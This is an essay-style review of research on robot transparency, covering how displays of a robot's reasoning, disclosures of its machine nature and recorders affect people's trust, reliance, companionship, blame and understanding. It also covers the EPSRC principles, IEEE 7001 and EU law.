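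The evidence from neuroradiology is weaker. Afroogh and colleagues write that detailed, fluent explanations by GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong, but they cite a 2023 assessment with GPT-3.5 in its title. The 2025 language-model experiments by Kim and colleagues therefore support their conclusion better.

### Explanations that people can check

The main evidence against this view comes from the same experiments. Kim and colleagues found that when a language model's answer came with sources, people relied less on incorrect answers and more appropriately on correct ones. People also treated inconsistencies in an explanation as a sign that the answer might be unreliable. The content of an explanation could therefore affect what people did if it gave them something to check or made a weakness visible. Kim and colleagues caution that worthless sources or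 broken links would presumably not help.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI systems. The systems were question-answering software, not robots. In one part of each game, the human players first agreed on an answer by themselves. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and decided whether to change their own.

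The teams generally used the AI well. Their first answers were right 43 per cent of the time and their final answers 82 per cent. When they started with a correct answer, they switched to an incorrect AI answer in only 1.7 per cent of cases. They more often failed to adopt a correct AI answer, which happened in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have helped. Overreliance rose above 10 per cent when both AI teammates gave the same wrong answer.

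Players switched from a wrong answer to a right one 12 per cent more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. In one game, one AI teammate agreed with the players' answer with 95 per cent confidence, while the other disagreed with 80 per cent confidence. After reading both explanations, the players chose the less confident AI's answer, which was correct, because its explanation was based on the wording of the question.

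But the players did not always judge explanations so carefully. Gor and colleagues compared the features that predicted whether an AI answer was correct with those that predicted whether players chose it. Correct answers tended to come with coherent reasoning and signs that the system had understood the question. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's words. Only the use of evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both. This partly supports the argument about persuasion, since even experts responded to surface features, and it suggests that a system could win their trust by quoting the question without understanding it.

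The researchers did not assign good and bad explanations at random, so the 12 per cent may not be an effect of the explanations. Better AI systems may have produced both better answers and better citations, or the systems may have cited clues more often when a question was easy. When players revised an answer, they also gave an explanation as the reason in only 4 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for agreement between the AI teammates.

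Evidence that people can check would usually be something they can see before the robot acts. The kitchen robot could show its camera picture of the label next to the words "heatproof bowl", and the person might notice that they don't match. Similarly, the person could notice a marker on the wrong cup. The sentence "I have checked that this bowl is safe" sounds more reassuring than either, but gives the person nothing to check. People also need time to check even good evidence. The trivia teams could discuss an explanation before they committed themselves, while someone standing beside a moving arm may have a second or two.

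Some people cannot check the evidence at all. But a robot guide dog could still warn a blind user that its camera software does not detect support beams, so the user would know to keep a hand out near beams, however confident the next announcement sounds.

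## The case that transparency makes some robots less useful

If a robot guide dog announces a false turn, a good display helps the user notice the error. A robot that keeps an elderly man company has no such task, and he might enjoy it less if he could see how it worked, even if it never made a mistake.

Wortham and Theodorou made this argument in 2017. In a factory, they write, the designer and the user both want the robot to finish the job. In a home or a hospital, people may want different things from the same robot. It may be a companion to the patient and a tool for the staff, who use it to monitor the patient covertly. The argument has four premises:

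1. A companion robot is useful to the extent that people get a sense of companionship from it.
2. That sense depends on how much agency they project onto the robot, or how far they treat it as having beliefs, desires and intentions of its own.
3. People who understand how the robot works may find it less intelligent, in the everyday sense, and so project less agency onto it.
4. Transparency helps people understand how the robot works.

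It follows that transparency may make a companion robot less useful.

They also support the second premise by arguing that people think of intelligent things as alive, and of living things as pursuing their own interests. If a living thing seeks someone out, that person must matter to it, which also raises the person's value in society. A robot that exists only to keep people company has no interests of its own, so its attention isn't flattering. Knowing what the robot is for could then be enough to spoil the companionship, even for someone who didn't know how its software worked.

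Wortham and Theodorou call this "merely hypothesis", and their own comparison with television gives a reason to doubt it. People know that a television has no agency, but one in the corner of the room still gives them something like company. They may consciously suspend disbelief, or they may have an unconscious agency detector that technology easily triggers. If the cause is the detector, understanding a robot should do little harm, because the detector works regardless of what people know. If the cause is suspended disbelief, a display that kept drawing attention to the machinery might well disrupt it, and the simplest remedy would be to let people turn the display off. A member of the Bath group, writing in The Conversation, suggested a similar control that would let users increase or reduce transparency.

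The group hoped to show that a robot could be transparent and still emotionally engaging. They planned trials in places such as retirement homes to test whether transparency made people feel more or less bonded to a robot. Some evidence already goes against the third premise. In an early experiment by the group, people who saw a live display of a robot's decisions were twice as sure that it was "thinking", and Pipitone and colleagues found that Pepper seemed more lifelike and intelligent after reasoning aloud. However, a robot can seem to think without being good company. These encounters were also short, and someone who read the same robot's plans every day for six months might find it much less interesting.

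Most of the other evidence comes from telling people they are dealing with a machine, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of showing them how the machine reasons.

### Telling children what a robot lacks

*Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) describes three earlier studies in which explaining robots to children seemed to make little difference. In one, Sherry Turkle and colleagues explained a robot's technology to children and let them control it, which did not interfere with their feelings of companionship. In another, children still believed that a robot had feelings and free will after seeing someone program it. In the third, children's views of a robot's mental abilities did not differ by whether it was introduced as a machine or a friend.

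These results fit poorly with the companion argument, because explaining how a robot works should reduce its perceived agency if that argument is right. But the studies used fairly crude measures. Two relied on interviews or group discussions, and the third on questions with only two possible answers. Van Straten and colleagues also suspected that the explanations had covered the wrong things, since a child can accept that people built and programmed a robot and still think it has a mind. So they decided to tell children directly which human capacities a robot lacks.

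The experiment involved 144 children aged 8 and 9 from Dutch primary schools. Each spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that played a guessing game, told a story and danced. Nao said the same things to every child, but an experimenter sitting beside it interrupted 14 times. With half the children she made ordinary remarks about subjects such as colours and fairy tales, while with the other half she explained what Nao lacked. For example, when Nao asked about a child's favourite colour, she explained that robots do not have favourite things. Later she turned Nao to face the wrong way and pointed out that it carried on without noticing.

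Afterwards the children answered questions on five-point scales.

| Average score (1 to 5) | Ordinary remarks (72 children) | Told what Nao lacks (72 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao has human capacities, such as thinking for itself | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Talking to Nao felt like talking to a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 |

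Every difference except the one in closeness was statistically significant. The largest was in human capacities, though some children may have been repeating what they had heard. The experimenter had just told them that Nao could not think for itself, and the questionnaire asked whether it could. Scores on a second scale, which overlapped less with her remarks, also fell sharply, from 3.53 to 2.22.

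The children's sense of talking to a person fell much less. Those who accepted that Nao could not think still mostly felt that they had been talking to someone. This resembles the television example and suggests that feeling accompanied depends less on beliefs about agency than the second premise implies.

The fall in trust needs careful interpretation. The children answered questions about whether Nao was honest and could keep a secret, not whether they would depend on it to do something. Nao probably hadn't deserved some of the trust it lost. An assistant in the room was secretly controlling the robot, so a child who told Nao a secret would have told two adults as well. The researchers hid this even from the children who heard about Nao's limits, whom the experimenter told that the computer inside Nao determined what it did.

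Closeness averaged 0.14 points lower among children who knew what Nao lacked, but this result is uncertain, as the reported figures are compatible with a true drop of nearly 0.4. In the University of Amsterdam's (2021) announcement of her doctoral thesis, van Straten said that children might get the benefits of a relationship with a robot without anyone "deceiving" them about its abilities.

*Transparent robots* (2023), a later and larger experiment from the same Amsterdam research school, introduced 276 children aged 8 to 10 to a robot. The robot told some of them that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. Those children trusted the robot less and felt less close to it than the others did. The statistical analysis linked both effects to seeing the robot as less human, as the companion argument predicts. Seeing the robot as less similar to themselves helped explain only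 the drop in closeness.

Van Straten and colleagues had suggested that children in the earlier experiment might have trusted Nao less because they felt it was withholding information that the experimenter then supplied. Trust also fell in the 2023 experiment, where the robot provided the information itself, so withholding is unlikely to be the whole reason. It is less clear why closeness fell only in the 2023 experiment. The effect may have been too small to show up in the first experiment's smaller sample, or children may react more strongly when a robot tells them about its own limits.

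The two experiments make the companion argument more plausible for children of this age, but they do not settle it, because closeness is not the same as benefit. The results do not show whether the children enjoyed the robot less or would have played with it for less time. In the 2020 experiment, average trust and closeness stayed well above the midpoint of the scale.

Some of the remarks in 2020 concerned how Nao worked. When Nao asked whether a child preferred fries or pancakes, the experimenter suggested answering "pizza", then explained that Nao could not respond properly because its computer held sentences only about fries and pancakes. But the researchers tested all 14 remarks together, so the effect of this one alone is unknown. It also revealed a limit of the robot rather than its reasons for acting, and a display of the robot's reasoning might leave children with a better opinion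 of it.

### Partners identified as machines

Adults can also treat a partner differently once they know it is a machine. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) studied this with software bots rather than physical robots. The 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

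About half the participants played with another person and the rest with a bot. In each group, the researchers correctly told about half the participants whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the others the opposite. The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

People cooperated in 46 per cent of decisions with bots and 41 per cent with humans, averaging over what they believed about their partner. The bots did better mainly because they kept cooperation steady, while it declined between humans. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less with any partner they thought was a bot, including real people whom the researchers had labelled as bots. That drop was enough to cancel the bots' advantage. When people knew they were playing with a bot, cooperation started lower than between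 humans who knew they were playing with humans, and caught up only as cooperation between those humans declined.

The label made no significant difference in the first round. By the second and third, people were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot, whatever it had done so far. This lowered their own earnings too, because players who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more (the correlation was 0.58). The bot's learning may have added to the losses. S++ keeps a running estimate of its expected payoff and becomes less likely to seek mutual cooperation when that estimate falls. The estimate fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot.

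The researchers also told 190 people, correctly, that their partner was a bot and that people seemed to do better when they treated it as a human. These participants cooperated no more than people who were not given this advice.

Knowing that their partner was a machine made the players trust it too little. They were biased against bots and stayed biased even when the bots cooperated. The loss here had little to do with companionship, unlike in the case of the children, who came to see Nao as less human after learning about its limits.

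Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues distinguish between transparency about how machines think and about "who they are", and tested only the second. Explaining the bot's reasoning might even have restored the cooperation lost when people learned their partner was a bot, because someone who knows that a partner rewards cooperation and punishes long runs of defection has a good reason to cooperate with it. The advice to treat the bot as a human gave no such reason. The researchers propose testing descriptions of a bot's learning abilities and willingness to cooperate, which would be much closer to showing its reasoning.

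### Whether a benefit based on a false belief counts

A critic can accept all these results and still deny that transparency makes a companion robot less useful to its user. Suppose a robot tells a man that it missed him while he was out, and he is happy because he believes it. If he later learns that the robot cannot miss anyone, he may stop enjoying its greetings. The critic would reply that he wanted to be missed and the robot never missed him, so transparency only showed him that he never had the benefit he thought he had. On this view, the robot was useful to the company that sold it, and perhaps to relatives who worried less about him.

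This reply works for affection and friendship, which people value partly because they take them to be real. It is weaker for other benefits, such as pain relief. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* is a 2020 study of a robot shaped like a baby seal. A person in less pain is better off whatever they believe about the seal. The players in the cooperation game also stood to earn more if they took their bot for a human, and those earnings were real. Television viewers can benefit without believing anything false.

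One way to decide which benefits count is to ask the people concerned whether they would accept being misled. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think the choice must be theirs, but point out that nobody can ask them case by case, because asking whether a machine may pass as human reveals that it is a machine. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy, much as orchestras agreed to hold auditions behind a screen. The researchers admit that the comparison is imperfect, since blind auditions are fairer as well as more efficient, while hiding a machine's nature may conflict with respect for the people who deal with it. Consent is particularly difficult to obtain for companion robots, because some of their users have dementia and may be unable to agree to a policy.

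Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist who commented on the experiment for Nature Middle East (2019), wanted people to have a right to know in most situations, or at least where they could suffer material or psychological harm. Whether makers owe people the truth even when it makes a robot less useful is a separate question, but Mittelstadt also made a point about usefulness. He said that contact with another person has benefits that are hard to quantify and that developers pursuing efficiency can easily ignore. If a man's family visits less often because he has a robot, a survey of how much he likes the robot won't measure that loss.

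### What a robot loses by seeming social

According to the argument about companion robots, the agency people project onto a robot is worth protecting. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, found that it also has a drawback when the robot makes mistakes.

The 50 participants, all men, each spent about two and a half hours over three sessions with a Pepper robot that a hidden operator controlled. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh". For the others, it did not move. In one task, each man imagined being stranded on an island and picked the most useful of three items, after which Pepper argued for another. In a second task, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could change his ranking. Pepper behaved well in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted,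 made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical reasons.

Pepper's influence fell from 0.25 to 0.10 after the errors, and trust ratings fell too, according to Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. The researchers measured influence by how often people changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion.

Accounts of the study differ on whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in it declined faster and more dramatically. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that stated trust fell sharply for both versions. People who lost trust in the expressive robot also took its advice less, but trust ratings for the motionless one did not predict what people did. The researchers' own summary, *Why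 a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), also reports that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. The narrower claim that expressiveness tied people's behaviour more closely to their trust is therefore safer than the claim that the expressive robot lost more trust, though even that narrower claim came from exploratory analyses of a small sample.

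The expressive robot's errors also produced more activity in brain regions that people use to work out what others intend. The researchers take this as a sign that participants treated the errors as rudeness, whereas the same errors by a motionless robot seemed more like technical faults. If so, people may find it harder to forgive a companion robot for interrupting them once they believe it has a mind.

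Some of this loss was good for users, though. A robot that gives illogical reasons for its choices should have less influence, and people who act on their loss of trust are better protected than people who only report it.

Topoglu and colleagues did not vary transparency. Pepper's nods did not show how it had reached its opinion of a painting, and the motionless Pepper was no more transparent. The experiment therefore cannot show that people would tolerate a transparent companion's mistakes better.

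Researchers testing the companion argument should treat a rise in oxytocin, a hormone often linked to bonding, as poor evidence that someone has bonded with a robot. Oxytocin rose during Pepper's errors, and higher levels were associated with lower trust in the expressive robot. In the PARO study, oxytocin fell in people who had contact with the robot, and those with lower levels were more willing to meet it again.

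In a 2016 study with the humanoid assistant BERT2, people preferred an expressive robot to a more efficient one, and Robohub reports that human-like signs of regret could counter their dissatisfaction. But the 2026 experiment suggests that expressiveness has limits, since Pepper's gestures did not make up for its errors. *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors*, another 2026 study, reached a similar conclusion about polite robots that do not look human.

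Some people who met BERT2 also hesitated to say no to it because they thought it might show more distress. That reluctance may help whoever wants people to keep using a robot, but it doesn't help someone who would rather switch it off. The robot could be more useful to that person if they learned that it has no feelings to hurt.

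## The case for transparency whatever it does to trust

The people who hesitated to say no to BERT2 in case it looked hurt misunderstood what it was. Some researchers think makers should prevent such mistakes even if people then trust the robot less. They say a robot should be open to inspection so that it does not deceive its users, engineers can find its faults, and people can work out who is responsible for what it does. If a care robot's screen shows that it is using last month's prescriptions, the patient ought to trust it less.

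Evidence that transparency fails to prevent deception or help explain accidents can count against this view, but trust ratings cannot. A display that users cannot understand leaves them as deceived as before, and a record that omits an accident's cause does not help anyone find it.

### The fourth principle of robotics

In September 2010, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and another British research council held a meeting on robots with people from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science. The group published five rules online in 2011, which are usually named after the EPSRC. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) later presented them in a journal. The rules are for people who design, sell and use robots, and the group did not intend them as strict laws.

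The fourth rule has two wordings. Under the semi-legal one, robots should not be designed "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and their machine nature should be transparent. The version for general readers leaves out transparency and only rules out using the illusion of emotions and intent to exploit vulnerable people. The group found this rule the hardest to express clearly.

The group was partly worried that once someone is attached to a robot toy, its manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs or desires and charge the family for meeting them. But they accepted that a robot may sometimes give the impression of real intelligence, as long as anyone who owns or deals with it can "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is. They suggested a visible bar code, or a register where a parent could look up what a toy does. A companion robot could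 therefore follow the rule and still be good company, so the rule conflicts less with the argument that transparency spoils companionship.

In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalls that the invited participants, not the councils' representatives, raised the point about deception. The academics agreed that the greatest moral hazards came from robots' charisma and people's eagerness to invest their identity in machines. If they were right, a high trust rating for an affectionate robot may be a sign of these hazards.

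Under the fifth rule, it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. The group regarded robots as tools, so a human is always to blame for the damage they cause. It preferred a register like the British one for cars, which would give an injured person somewhere to start. However, a register would not show whether the designer or the user caused an accident. To determine that, someone has to know what the robot did and why.

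### From bar codes to inspectable decisions

Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, argue that the fourth rule should lead to more than documentation, which users have to find, read and understand. In the 2016 version of the paper, Theodorou and colleagues pointed out that elderly people and other non-specialists may struggle with the technical terms in manuals.

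They also considered robots that explain themselves only when they detect their own abnormal behaviour. This is useful, but a robot may fail to detect its own misbehaviour. Since the rule against deception always applies, they concluded that information about a robot's ordinary decisions should always be available too.

That conclusion goes further than the rule. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't deceive anyone about being a machine, even if its owner doesn't know why it avoids the kitchen. The better arguments for inspectable decisions concern faults and accountability. With a live plan diagram, a developer can trace an unwanted action to the plan element that triggered it, and then to the sensor reading behind that.

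Theodorou and colleagues imagine a military robot that mistakes a civilian building for a terrorist hideout and acts against it. Blaming the right person would not reverse the damage. They want people to correct such errors, make amends where they can and learn from them to prevent others, which requires knowing something about how the robot went wrong.

They would also require transparency where nobody is trying to build trust, including when robots compete with people. Here they differ from researchers who design displays to help human and robot teammates work together. But they acknowledge that the data that lets people inspect a robot may also be useful to hackers, companies and governments.

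### Transparency as a substitute for trust

Joanna Bryson and Paul Rauwolf have argued that transparency reduces the need for trust. Their argument underlies the first of the two doubts from 2017, that people may need trust only where they cannot see for themselves.

A made-up example shows how a display could replace trust without changing anyone's opinion of the robot. A nurse receives supplies from a delivery robot that is right with probability *p*. Checking a delivery takes *c* minutes and always reveals a mistake, while a mistake that the nurse misses takes *L* minutes to put right. Accepting a delivery unchecked costs (1 − *p*)*L* minutes on average, so the nurse saves time by doing so only if

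*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose checking a robot's delivery takes a nurse 5 minutes and missing a mistake wastes 100. The nurse should then accept deliveries unchecked if the robot is right more than 95 per cent of the time. If a display cuts the check to 1 minute, that threshold rises to 99 per cent. A nurse working with a robot that is right 97 per cent of the time should therefore check its deliveries only if it has the display.

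The nurse is making better use of a robot that is only as reliable as before. The nurse's opinion of the robot may not have changed, in which case a trust questionnaire would show no effect. A researcher who looked only at the logs might mistake the extra checking for distrust.

Displaying a robot's reasoning works only if the display is accurate and takes less time to read than the check it replaces. Most users cannot test a display themselves, so they depend on someone else having tested it.

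### IEEE 7001

A technical standard gives testers something to measure a robot against. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) were drafting one for autonomous systems, from care robots to chatbots, when they explained how it works in *IEEE P7001*. The engineering body IEEE (2022) published the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, in March of that year.

The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and understandable to the recipient. A false explanation would therefore not comply, even if people found it reassuring.

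Five groups of stakeholders each have their own transparency scale, from 0 (none) to 5 (the maximum achievable). Winfield and colleagues give examples of what each group needs.

| Group | Basic information | Fuller information |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A simple answer to "why did you do that?" | Answers to questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?" |
| Public and bystanders | Notice at the start that this is an autonomous system | Warnings about the data it collects |
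| Safety certifiers | Documents showing how the maker tested the system | Source code and everything needed to repeat the tests |
| Accident investigators | Events before and during the accident | The robot's internal decision-making before the accident |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Findings from investigators and others | Evidence that the maker assessed the ethical risks |

With the first kind of question, a user asks a care robot to explain something that has already happened. With the second, a patient can find out what the robot would do after a fall before one happens.

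Level 1 requires what people might expect of a well-designed system at the time, or what makers could easily add. Higher levels are stricter, and some required solutions that researchers were still working on. At each level, an assessor decides whether the required property is demonstrably present. This makes transparency testable, but a robot could explain itself clearly and users could still misunderstand it.

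Winfield and colleagues, who support the standard, write that transparency both builds and calibrates users' confidence, and the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* predicts greater overall trust. But a robot would keep its rating under the standard even if users trusted it less after seeing its explanations.

### A flight recorder for robots

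Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box". Alonso and de la Puente (2018) describe it in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* as the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would help investigators learn how and why an accident happened.

After an accident, investigators need to know why a robot acted as it did so that they can tell what to fix and whom to hold responsible. According to the IEEE Standards Association, driverless cars carried only simple event recorders, whose data showed what had gone wrong but not why. Suppose a care robot knocks over a patient's walking frame. A log of its movements might show that it turned left without slowing down, but investigators would still need to know whether the camera software missed the frame, the planner allowed too little room or someone at the hospital had raised the speed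 limit.

A recorder may not provide such an answer for every robot. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can be very difficult to design into neural networks and systems that keep learning. A recorder could save every camera image and motor command from a vision-language-action model without saving a reason that anyone could read. It could also save the model's reasoning trace, but the trace would show why the robot acted only if it was faithful.

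Recorders can also intrude on the people they are meant to protect. A care robot's log may contain months of a patient's life at home. Boden and colleagues argue that the medical benefit of round-the-clock monitoring must be weighed against privacy, and that data should be kept only for a limited time.

### Whom people blame

People form ideas about who is at fault long before an investigation. *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023) describes observations of nurses who, when a hospital delivery robot behaved inexplicably, blamed co-workers for disturbing it.

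In *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds tested whether explanations could change this. In their two-by-two experiment, the robot was either more or less autonomous and either did or did not explain its unexpected behaviour. People gave the more autonomous robot more credit and more blame, and gave themselves and other participants less of both. When the robot explained itself, they blamed other participants less but did not blame the robot any less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

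*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023) notes that people gave the autonomous robot more blame or credit even if its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the task, which may be unfair to the robot's makers.

Later experiments mostly support the finding about autonomy. According to NC State, people in a 2019 study by Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan usually blamed the robot when told that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. The researchers wondered whether such robots would make it harder to hold employees accountable. The results of *Hazardous machinery* (2024) are somewhat reassuring. People blamed machines involved in accidents more when the researchers called them "autonomous robots", but they blamed the humans responsible for safety about as much either way. However, *Who is responsible?* (2025)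 cites a study in which people held partners with less apparent agency more responsible.

Later evidence about explanations is sparser, but in the 2025 experiment with the medicine robot, a detailed explanation likewise reduced blame of the user but not of the robot. In a study by Hsiung and colleagues, 55 people carried a weighted box with a human partner. Those who had no surprising event to point to tended to blame themselves when the task went badly. Patients may similarly blame themselves when a robot fails for no visible reason.

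Explanations can therefore spare people blame, which is a benefit even if trust stays the same. But these experiments do not show that people blamed the right party. A robot that says it dropped a tray because someone stood in its way might be right, or it might have reacted too slowly. Its manufacturer wrote the software that produces the explanation and has an interest in who gets blamed, so investigators also need records to check the explanation against.

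### What the law requires

EU law treats disclosing that a system is AI separately from explaining what it does. Article 50 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The article does not require the system to show its reasoning.

The Act sets stricter requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. They must log events automatically and be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output. These duties would help a hospital more directly than its patients, and the 2026 amendments postponed them. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions that seriously affect them, but the organisation that used the system has to give it, so the robot does not need a screen for this.

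Alonso and de la Puente mention another right to explanations, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It covers automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, such as refusing a loan, so it would rarely apply to a robot's choice of cup.

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 comes closest to requiring robots to show their reasoning. Where relevant, machines that have varying levels of autonomy and whose behaviour evolves by itself must communicate their planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, for example what the machine will do and why. The regulation was written to apply from January 2027. A worker who runs a robot is clearly an operator, but a patient it serves may not be.

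### The person beside the robot

Critics can object that much of this transparency comes too late. If a robot knocks over a patient's walking frame, investigators may learn why from its flight recorder a month later, but the patient needed to know which way the robot was about to turn. Giving a certifier the source code would not have helped the patient at that moment either.

Winfield and colleagues reply that different people need different kinds of transparency. An engineer may want every sensor reading, while a patient wants a short answer. Theodorou and colleagues suggest that a display could show some users a simple progress bar and let others open the full plan. Records can also help patients indirectly, because engineers who use them to find the cause of one accident may prevent another.

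This answers the objection if makers provide the patient's display as well as the investigator's record. But with a separate scale for each group, a robot could score well for investigators and badly for users, so a buyer should ask for each score. The patient in the next bed may need to know where the robot is going as much as its user does. But as a bystander, that patient might learn only that it is a robot and is recording them.

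## Do people understand a robot better when they see its reasoning?

Most arguments for and against reasoning displays depend on the assumption that a display helps people understand the robot. Researchers at the University of Bath tested this assumption in 2016 and 2017 on people who had no training with the robot.

Seeing a robot's reasoning may help even its designers. In their 2017 chapter *Robot transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson write that designers find it hard to interpret their own robots' behaviour just by watching.

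### How R5 chooses its next action

R5 is a small, cheap robot on tracks, with infrared sensors at its corners and a moving head that measures distances and detects body heat. It searches an area for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapses. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, describe how the robot's planning software, Instinct, repeatedly selects an action based on what the sensors detect. The plan has six drives, which are roughly goals. Each drive has a priority and a releaser, the condition that allows it to take control. If several drives meet their conditions at once, the one with the highest priority takes control.

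| Rank | Drive | What releases it | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sleep | Enough time has passed and an obstacle is close | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| 2 | Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for example because R5 is stuck | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| 3 | Moving So Look | R5 is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
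| 4 | Detect Human | R5 senses heat near an obstacle, some distance from where it last confirmed a person | Moves and flashes coloured lights so that the person will walk around in front of it |
| 5 | Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors detect something very near | Backs up and turns towards the clearer side |
| 6 | Roam | R5 is not asleep | Wanders, slowing down and turning to avoid obstacles |

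Sleep ranks highest, but its priority starts very low and rises over time, so R5 does not sleep constantly. It sleeps only next to an obstacle, because a motionless robot in the middle of the floor could trip someone.

Suppose R5 is roaming towards a bucket and its corner sensors detect infrared light reflected from the side. That triggers Emergency Avoid, which outranks Roam, so Instinct interrupts Roam. R5 reverses a little, compares the readings from its left and right sensors and turns a fixed number of degrees towards the less blocked side. The condition for Roam has been met throughout, so R5 starts wandering again once the bucket is out of range. Someone watching might think it had inspected the bucket and lost interest.

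Whenever Instinct runs an element of the plan, it sends text over wifi indicating whether the element is executing, still in progress, successful, unsuccessful or in error, and what the element senses. A server logs these reports, and a program called ABOD3 uses them to animate a chart of the plan. As R5 backs away from the bucket, the box labelled Emergency Avoid lights up, and it fades when Instinct stops calling that drive. The chart therefore comes from the planner's own record of its steps, which a neural network may not have.

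ABOD3 can show every level of the plan, but in the first experiment the researchers hid most of the detail to keep the chart clear. Viewers could see that Emergency Avoid was active, but not how R5 had chosen which way to turn.

### The video and the science centre

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen that contained various objects and a researcher. For 23 of them, the video also included the ABOD3 chart, synchronised with R5's movements. The researchers matched the two groups as closely as they could, giving priority to gender and the number of programmers.

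Everyone then answered the same questionnaire, which asked them to explain in their own words what R5's task was, why it stopped every so often, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher gave each answer 2 points if it was accurate, 1 if it was partly accurate, and 0 if it was wrong or missing. The question about stopping turned out to be ambiguous, because R5 also pauses briefly to scan, so the researchers left it out. The other three questions gave each person a total score from 0 to 6.

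The second experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol, where R5 was an exhibit. Fifty-five adults watched it for at least three minutes, then filled in the questionnaire on paper while R5 was still moving in front of them. A large monitor beside the pen showed the live chart during some periods and was off during others.

| | Video, no chart (22 people) | Video with chart (23) | Science centre, no chart (28) | Science centre with chart (27) |
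|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood R5's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said R5 was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Average rating of R5's intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

People who saw the chart understood R5 considerably better in both experiments. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant with the video (*t* = 2.86, *p* = 0.0065) and at the science centre (*t* = 3.39, *p* = 0.0013). If the chart had no effect, a difference as large as the one in the video experiment would occur only about once in 150 attempts. The size of the benefit is less certain, as the results are compatible with a true gain of about half a point to 2.6 points.

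Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson had reported the video experiment a year earlier in *What Does the Robot Think?* (2016). They gave an effect size of 0.53, which is usually considered moderate, but the effect size calculated from the averages and standard deviations in the same paper is about 0.85, which is large.

Scores also varied more among people who saw the chart. The chart may have helped some of them a lot and others hardly at all, although low scores also have less room to vary.

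### What people still got wrong

Many people misunderstood what R5 was doing even when they could see the chart. One participant with a science or technology background thought R5 was making a 3D map and might be about to throw something into the bucket. Others thought it was aiming for a black spot or trying to identify an abstract picture in the pen. All of them had watched the version of the video where a box labelled Detect Human lit up whenever R5 was looking for someone. Without a good model of the robot, people seem to have guessed its purpose from the objects around it.

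Sleep was particularly hard to recognise. For the science centre, the researchers reworded the ambiguous question to ask why R5 stopped when all its lights went out, and only six people answered it correctly.

The researchers counted this question in the second experiment, which makes the average score of 3.52 harder to interpret. The reported range is still 0 to 6, but four questions worth 2 points each would make the maximum 8. The average would then be 44 per cent of the maximum instead of 59 per cent. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups, since both answered the same questions, but it does affect the estimate of how much people understood.

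At the science centre, 89 per cent of those who saw the chart said they understood what R5 was trying to do. The question covered only R5's objective, so this figure is not directly comparable with the accuracy score. Still, people who feel they understand a robot are unlikely to ask for a better display. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026) similarly suggest that users who do not understand what a product of any kind is doing may not notice that anything is missing, so they may not ask for more transparency when a company tests it.

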